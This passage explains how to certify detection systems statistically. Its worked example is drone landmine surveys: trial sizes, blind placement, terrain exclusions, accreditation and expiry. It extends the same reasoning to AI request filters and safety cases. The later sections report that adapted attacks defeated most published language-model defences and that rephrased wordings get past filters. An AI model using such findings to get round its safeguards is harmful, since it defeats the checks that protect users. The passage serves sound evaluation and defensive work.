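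The outermost mine determines where the boundary should go, which is a reason to require 99% even though a survey team needs only one find to know that a field is dangerous. If the software misses the outermost mine, deminers may never search the ground where it lies, as happened with some of the wrongly drawn boundaries that GICHD described.

### Defining a target and a miss

A target is a PFM-1, a PMN-2 (a larger anti-personnel mine) or a TM-62 (an anti-tank mine) that lies on the surface with at least half of its upper side visible from directly above. The placement team photographs each mine from above shortly before the flight. Two people decide from those photographs which mines count as targets before anyone sees the system's output. Otherwise, the testers could excuse a miss by deciding afterwards that a leaf had covered too much of the mine.

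The system misses a target if the final map has no confirmed or suspect point within 1 metre of it. If the model boxes a mine and the reviewer removes the box, that is also a miss, because the certificate covers the model and the reviewer together.

The system must also produce no more than one false alarm per hectare after review. At that rate, a circle with a radius of 1 metre has only a 0.03% chance of containing a false alarm, so lucky hits will barely affect the result.

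### Sizing and laying out the trial

The zero-miss rule calls for 299 mines in each terrain with none missed, or 1,196 in all. The testers use about 100 of each type in each terrain. The 99% claim then applies to this mix of types, since detecting all 100 PFM-1s would support a POD of only 97% for that type. If the authority requires a 99% POD for the PFM-1 alone, the trial needs 299 of them in each terrain.

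Even a system with a POD of 99.9% has only a 74% chance of passing the test in any one terrain and a 30% chance of passing in all four. The developer should see these figures before agreeing to the plan.

The testers choose 23 five-hectare sites for each terrain and lay an average of 13 mines at each, or 2.6 per hectare. NPA's surveys confirmed about 2.7 points per hectare, so the reviewer will encounter mines about as often as in real work. The 92 sites cover 460 hectares, 64 times the area of the 2024 trial in Ukraine. The testers can reduce the cost by moving the same inert mines from site to site.

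If each mine appears in eight overlapping photographs, the 299 mines in one terrain produce 2,392 views, but the testers still count only 299 trials, one for each mine. These trials may not be fully independent, because mines at one site lie in the same soil and are photographed in the same light on the same flight. With a correlation of 0.02 within sites, the 299 mines would be equivalent to about 241 independent ones, and finding all of them would support a detection rate of 98.8% instead of 99%. Using 29 sites of 13 mines in each terrain would make up for a correlation of that size. The testers should estimate the correlation from earlier flights and set the number of sites before the test starts.

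The developer must not use any image from the test sites to train the model, tune it or choose its threshold. Withholding random photographs is not enough, because the model could have learned the same field from neighbouring photographs. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study in which accuracy fell from 99.3% on partly withheld data to 71.5% on completely withheld data. The developer hands over the final version before the testers lay the first mine.

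### Keeping the positions secret

The placement team has no contact with the drone crew or the reviewer until the reviewer submits the final map. It chooses the positions at random and varies the number of mines per site, with none at some sites, so the reviewer cannot guess when to stop looking.

The people who lay the surface mines leave tracks. In images taken from 10 metres up, the reviewer could follow a line of footprints in ploughed soil to a mine, and the model could learn to respond to trampled grass. The team therefore also walks to randomly chosen empty spots and leaves harmless objects at some of them. Crowther and Shepel recommend placing items at least a week before a trial, and preferably a month or longer. The plan allows a month. The team then checks every position again, because wind or an animal may have moved a light mine.

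The team uses real inert mines and covers any training marks. Two people separately record each mine's position with a satellite receiver and settle any disagreement before the flight. A single miss decides the outcome of the trial, so one wrong coordinate could make a good system fail.

### Testing in the district where the team will work

A system that passes the main trial still needs a local test before its first survey in each new district. A local placement team lays 30 mines in each certified terrain found there, under the same blind conditions as in the main trial. If the system's POD has fallen to 90%, it has a 96% chance of missing at least one of the 30. The test would almost certainly detect a collapse like the one at Binghamton. Like the local test of the request filter, it cannot rule out a smaller drop or replace the main trial.

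The crew should fly the local test with its own drone and in normal working conditions. During the 2024 trial in Ukraine, four of the seven organisations could not survey the larger area, partly because of high winds, flight bans and faulty equipment. The testers also noticed signs of electronic interference and weaker satellite positioning. If a drone recorded its position 3 metres off, every find would count as a miss under the 1-metre rule, even if the reviewer saw every mine.

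### Rules for a failed terrain

Before the trial, the authority, the testers and the developer sign these rules:

1. A terrain with no misses goes on the certificate, provided the false alarm rate is within the limit.
2. A terrain with one or two misses stays off the certificate.
3. Three or more misses in any terrain mean that the authority refuses the whole certificate.
4. Nobody may add mines to a terrain or redefine it after seeing the results.
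5. The developer may apply again for a failed terrain with a full trial at new sites, and any later certificate must report the earlier failure.

Without rule 3, dropping failed terrains would make it easier for a bad system to get a certificate. A system that misses exactly 1% of mines in every terrain has about a 5% chance of passing in any one of them, but an 18% chance of passing in at least one of the four. Rule 3 reduces that 18% to 1.3%, because such a system will usually miss three or more mines in at least one terrain. A system that misses only 0.1% has about a 1.4% chance of being refused a certificate under the same rule.

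The authority chose a trial with 299 mines per terrain, which allowed only one attempt within the same certification. Planning for a second attempt would have required 97.5% confidence in each attempt, and therefore 368 mines per terrain.

### Two misses in the grass

The trial produces the following result, with false alarms below the limit in all four terrains.

| Terrain | Mines | Misses | POD supported at 95% confidence | Decision |
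|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughed soil | 299 | 0 | 99.0% | Certify |
| Gravel | 299 | 0 | 99.0% | Certify |
| Crop stubble | 299 | 0 | 99.0% | Certify |
| Short grass | 299 | 2 | 97.9% | Leave out |
| All four pooled | 1,196 | 2 | 99.5% | Not used |

In short grass, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.1%, about twice the limit. Pooling the terrains would hide this, because two misses among 1,196 mines easily support a POD of 99%. A pooled test would pass with as many as six misses, even if all six were in short grass. The upper bound for short grass would then be 3.9%, so a team working only in that terrain could miss nearly four times as many mines as the certified limit allows.

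The two misses do not prove that grass is harder than the other terrains, because two random misses would land in the same terrain about a quarter of the time. But the developer asked for a claim about grass, and the trial does not support it.

Under the rules, the authority certifies the system for ploughed soil, gravel and stubble, and excludes short grass. It has no grounds to refuse the whole certificate, because no terrain had three misses. Rule 4 prevents it from extending the grass trial, although another 329 mines without a miss would raise the result to 99%.

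An investigation finds that the model drew no box around one of the two missed mines, a PFM-1 in the shadow of a hedge. It boxed the other, also in shadow, but the reviewer removed the box. The developer asks the authority to certify the system for grass in full sunlight. The authority refuses under rule 4, because almost any two missed mines have something in common, and a certifier who could exclude that feature after the test would rarely fail anyone. The developer can retrain the model, write a new instruction for the reviewer and test the sunlit-grass claim at new sites.

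Excluding grass works only if survey teams can recognise it. A stubble field with weeds could count as stubble or grass, so the plan treats any 5-metre square as grass if living plants cover more than a tenth of it. The team marks these squares on the map as unsearched until another method has been used there, and must not treat a lack of points in them as evidence of safety.

### Buried mines, new types and taller grass

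The trial doesn't measure how well the system finds buried mines, because the plan excludes them from the definition of a target. This exclusion matters more over time, because scatterable mines often lie close to the surface in active war zones but may later become buried or concealed in the landscape (Binghamton University, 2026). Suppose soil or leaves cover 30% of the mines in a district and the system finds none of those. Even if it finds 99% of the visible ones, it will miss about 31% of all the mines.

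The certificate also covers only three types of mine. If an army starts using a fourth, the model may overlook it, or the reviewer may dismiss it as rubbish. Laying a few dozen inert examples at new sites could quickly show that the system fails on the new type, but supporting a 99% claim for that type would require another 299 in each terrain. Until then, a survey team that learns of the new type from soldiers, residents or accident reports should not rely on the system to find it.

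Plant growth can make the certificate misleading even if the terrain and mine types stay the same. A stubble field that was bare during the trial in March may be full of weeds by June. Less than half of the upper side of a mine beneath the weeds is then visible, so the mine is not a target under the plan, and overlooking it does not count as a miss. The official miss rate could stay below 1% while the survey leaves more and more mines off the map. The drone crew therefore has to measure plant cover on the day of each flight and treat ground where it exceeds the limit as unsearched, even if the same field passed a few months earlier.

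## Writing the certificate and deciding when it expires

A certificate can become misleading even if nobody changes the system, as when the stubble field fills with weeds. Mine action authorities limit this risk by accrediting particular people, animals, machines and procedures. Each accreditation expires after a set time, or earlier if something important changes.

### What an accreditation covers

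In Lebanon, LMAC separately accredits the organisation, its written procedures, each dog and each handler. A dog may search only for the kinds of explosive item used in its training. In South Sudan, the National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines South Sudan Part 1 Demining* (2024) also pair each dog with its handler, and a team that changes needs a new accreditation suited to the extent of the change.

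A British government register, *List of accredited explosives detection dog teams*, lists each pair of handler and dog separately, so a handler who works with two dogs has two entries. Each entry gives the handler's identification number, the dog's name, breed and microchip number, and an expiry date. There is no column for test results or for the substances a dog can detect, which means a customer can check that a team is accredited but not how well it performed.

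Accreditation periods are similar in the four countries below.

| Country | Organisation | Team, dog or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 2 years | 1 year, under an operational licence |
| Lebanon (2023) | At least 1 year | At least 1 year |
| South Sudan (2024) | – | At most 12 months |
| Sri Lanka (2010 edition) | 2 years | At most 1 year |

Sri Lanka and South Sudan both tie these periods to the demining season, but a miss rate can change much faster. The dogs near Kabul did far worse in April than they had the previous October. To account for quick changes in people's performance, LMAC generally suspends an individual's accreditation after 15 days away from work, until that person passes a refresher course.

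Accreditation may also be renewed without new evidence. South Sudan automatically renews the accreditation of teams that work without a seasonal break, unless the authority decides otherwise. Dogs have an outside check every three months, but the accreditation test needs only three targets per dog. A dog that finds all three, and all three again at each of three later checks of the same size, has found 12 out of 12 targets, which supports a POD of only 78%.

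### What ends an accreditation

A dog in South Sudan fails its test if it misses one target or gives more than three false indications. Its organisation should then look for the root cause and may present the dog again only after confirming that the correction worked.

When inspectors find a mine on finished land, GICHD advises authorities to record a critical nonconformity, fail the land and require remedial action. South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority also applies the term to serious breaches of procedure, such as working without medical support. It can stop work at the site, order retraining or monitor the team more closely. It can also suspend accreditation, normally temporarily, and can apply the suspension to the whole organisation if failures in several teams suggest a common problem.

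If an accident or a missed mine reveals a fault in equipment or an approved procedure, the authority warns every organisation that uses the same equipment or procedure. AI developers need a similar arrangement, because a thousand customers may run the same faulty model.

Before terminating an accreditation, the authority must also decide who will re-search the land already searched under it. Sri Lanka and Cambodia have the same rule. A hospital that withdraws a faulty X-ray program faces the same problem with the patients the program has already cleared.

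One miss does not prove that a certificate was wrong. Suppose a system certified to miss at most 1% of targets has since encountered 500 known targets. If its true miss rate were exactly 1%, it would miss five on average, and ten or more only about 3% of the time. The certifier could investigate every miss and suspend the certificate after ten. A single miss should be enough to suspend it if the cause, such as an incorrect threshold, affects every search.

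### A model certificate

The drone system in the worked example could receive this certificate. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Detection model 4.2, identified by its file fingerprint; fixed threshold; specified camera at 10 metres; one trained reviewer |
| Permitted use | Finding surface-laid mines and helping to draw hazard boundaries, but not releasing land because the system found nothing |
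| Targets | PFM-1, PMN-2 and TM-62 mines on the surface, with at least half the upper side visible from above |
| Definition of a miss | No confirmed or suspect point within 1 metre of the target |
| Conditions | Ploughed soil, gravel and crop stubble, with living plants covering no more than a tenth of any 5-metre square |
| Trial | Blind, March 2026, first attempt; 299 mines in each terrain, about 100 of each type |
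| Misses | None in any certified terrain |
| Bound and confidence | Miss rate of at most 1% in each terrain for this mix of mines, with 95% confidence, treating finds as independent |
| False alarms | Below the limit of one per hectare after review |
| Exclusions | Short grass, where the system missed 2 of 299; buried or covered mines; all other mine types |
| Local test | 30 mines per certified terrain before the first survey in a new district |
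| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier after an unapproved change, a new mine type in the area or a suspension |
| Responsibility | Names of the authority that signed, the testers and the holder of the full results |

The file fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file. Any change to the file produces a different code, so the code identifies the model as the microchip number identifies the dog.

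The developer might prefer to advertise the system as "99% accurate". That could mean that it classified 99% of image squares correctly, which is easy when nearly all of them are empty, or that 99% of its reports were correct, which leaves out every mine it failed to report. Even if the system found 99 of 100 mines, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.7%. The phrase also omits the terrain, mine types and software version, so a buyer cannot tell whether the figure applies to the field they need to survey.

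### Which software updates need a new test

A developer can replace an AI model overnight, whereas a metal detector may keep the same circuits for years. *Organizational Accreditation and Operational License for Mine Action Operators*, from Cambodia's mine action authority (CMAA), has a useful rule for changes to procedures and equipment. A minor change within the scope of the licence needs no further action, a significant one may need an on-site assessment, and a substantial one that invalidates the original conditions needs a new licence. The operator has to report the change, and CMAA decides whether to reassess. Failing to disclose a major change is a ground for suspension.

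A certifier could sort software changes in the same way:

- **Minor:** The change cannot affect which targets the system reports, such as a new colour for points on the map. The developer reruns stored cases and confirms that the detections are identical.
- **Significant:** The change affects part of the system in a predictable way. Lowering the detection threshold, for example, should not make the model miss more mines, but it will give the reviewer more boxes to check. The certifier repeats the test of the reviewer and the false alarm rate.
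- **Substantial:** The developer retrains the model, replaces the camera or adds a new kind of target. The system needs a full trial.

Retraining often improves a model, but its average performance can rise while one kind of target becomes harder to detect. As Littlewood and Strigini argued about repaired software, the old version's successes do not automatically count as evidence for the new one.

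Stored cases can make the new trial cheaper. Any target that the new version misses was either missed by the old version or found by it, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of the old version's finds that the new version misses

Suppose a request filter has a certified miss rate of at most 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Its developer runs a new version on 2,995 stored dangerous requests that the old version blocked, and the new version blocks them all. With 95% confidence, the new version therefore misses at most 0.1% of the dangerous requests that the old one would block. Adding the two limits gives a total miss rate of at most 0.5%, with at least 90% confidence. The stored requests must be independent and represent the targets on the certificate. The developer must also not have used them to train or adjust the new version, a condition that is easy to break because they are good training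 material.

Frequent updates also create more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a company tests a new version every month on 299 fresh targets, and every version misses exactly 1% of targets. The chance that at least one of the twelve versions passes is 46%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need about 546 targets for each test.

Some regulators let developers agree on changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2024) explains how makers of AI medical software can describe planned changes and the tests for each one in their original application. They can then make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Other substantial modifications require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing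 that a system meets the Act's requirements.

Such a plan works only if it sets tests that an update can fail, such as a requirement of no misses on 299 new targets. Almost any update would satisfy a promise to "monitor performance."

### People who search for the misses

A miss rate measured on fixed cases does not limit the miss rate under deliberate attack, because people can rephrase a blocked request. Suppose a filter blocks all 2,995 independent test requests, which supports a miss rate of at most 0.1% for requests like those. If someone then posts online a wording that gets through, the filter's miss rate for people who copy it is 100%, even though the original trial was sound and the software hasn't changed.

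Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *The Attacker Moves Second* by adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences for language models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low miss rate on old attacks can therefore be almost worthless against someone who studies the defence. Ordinary users have less skill and time than these researchers, so the 90% figure does not predict how often people will get past a filter in practice.

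The test with recruited attackers described earlier gives a more relevant bound. If 59 attackers work separately for ten hours each and all fail, the result supports the claim that at most 5% of similar people would succeed in ten hours. That rate may still be too high. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will, and that person can tell the others how.

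The certificate for an attacked system therefore needs to expire after certain events as well as on a set date. The company could agree to suspend the claim as soon as someone demonstrates a repeatable way past the filter, then repair the filter and test it against attackers who know about the repair. The evaluator should also measure how long the company takes to notice and stop a new attack, because the harm depends on how many people can use the attack before it is stopped.

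### Harms that nobody listed

A survey team can list the mines that armies used in a district, although the list may be incomplete. Listing everything dangerous that someone could ask a language model is much harder. If the evaluators never thought of a particular harm, their test contains no examples of it, and the filter could miss every request involving it.

Evaluators can estimate part of this gap with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's:

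chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose a company sorts 1,000 real dangerous requests into 60 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. About 1.2% of future dangerous requests would be of kinds not on the list. If the filter misses at most 0.4% of requests of the listed kinds but all requests of new kinds, its overall miss rate could be about 1.6%, four times the certified figure.

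This estimate is probably too low. The company can count only requests that someone recognised as dangerous, and the most unfamiliar ones are the easiest to overlook. The formula also assumes that future requests come from the same mixture as past ones, which may stop being true when new technology makes a new kind of harm possible. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides requests into kinds.

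LMAC can keep a dog away from a site that may contain an explosive the dog has not learned to find, but a company usually cannot keep unlisted requests away from a public chatbot. The certificate should therefore name the kinds of harm in the test and state that its bound covers no others. It should also name the person who will review new kinds of harm and add them to the next test.

### Safety cases

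A safety case is a written argument, based on test results and other evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The other evidence is needed because test results alone cannot show that a company will run the certified version, notice new attacks or keep the system within its permitted use. Engineers use safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft.

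The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that someone can check. For the request filter described earlier, the main claim might be that no more than 10 dangerous requests a year receive a dangerous answer. The company could support it with four claims:

1. The filter receives at most 36,500 dangerous requests a year.
2. The filter misses at most 0.27% of them, or about 99.
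3. The language model refuses at least nine out of ten of the requests that the filter misses, which leaves about 10.
4. The software in use is the software that the evaluators tested.

Setting out the argument this way shows which evidence is weak. Supporting the third claim requires at least 29 requests that got past the filter, all of which the model then refused. If the filter misses 0.27% of dangerous requests, the evaluators will need to send about 10,700 of them to collect those 29. Uncertainty also accumulates, so if the second and third claims each have 95% confidence, the company can be only 90% confident that both are true.

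The main criticism of safety cases is that people often write them after deciding that a system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished its safety case the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

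In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) makes the more general objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them and overlook evidence that does not. Leveson recommends that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

This is a serious objection, but leaving out the written argument would not solve the problem. Anyone who relies on a test result still assumes that the test resembles real use, and a safety case at least states that assumption so that critics can challenge it. The company can reduce the bias by setting the acceptable miss rate before the trial, as the authority did for the drone system, and by paying an independent team to find faults in the argument. The safety case should include the team's objections even if the company rejects them.

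### Who signs

In mine action, a national authority or a body acting for it usually signs the accreditation. CMAA bars staff who monitor operators from direct involvement with organisations that make or supply demining equipment. If CMAA terminates an operator's licence, the operator can appeal to a committee that includes a representative of the operator. These rules make the decision more independent, but the authority can still approve a dog after a test with very few targets.

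In the United States, manufacturers of driverless cars certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard limits the share of pedestrians that the software may miss. California also requires permits for testing and public operation. In the EU, a national authority must approve each type of fully automated vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

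The EU's 2022 regulation on these vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing that rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo has reported. The criterion limits deaths rather than misses, so a manufacturer would still have to work out how many missed pedestrians that rate allows.

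Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for screening job applicants, carry out the conformity assessment and sign off on it themselves. AI in a medical device generally needs an outside body's approval if medical device law already requires that approval. The Act requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. It does not set the thresholds, so a developer could choose a miss rate of 5% and test with too few targets to show that the system meets it.

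These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in a US state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law applies to developers rather than individual detectors or filters, so an audit may not measure how many dangerous requests a company's filter misses.

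Two AI companies voluntarily admitted outside assessors in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

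*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Both arrangements give outsiders a better view of how the companies work than a test of a finished product could. But a redaction could remove details readers need to judge a result, and a delayed report may describe a model the company has already replaced. The companies and assessors could agree beforehand not to redact the software version, the number of trials, the number of misses or the exclusions, since none of these would help an attacker much.

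None of these regimes appears to require a numerical upper bound on the miss rate with a stated confidence level, but a buyer can still demand one. UNMAS says a mine action organisation may find its quality requirements in contracts and task orders, among other places. A hospital or government department could similarly make the model certificate a condition of purchase.
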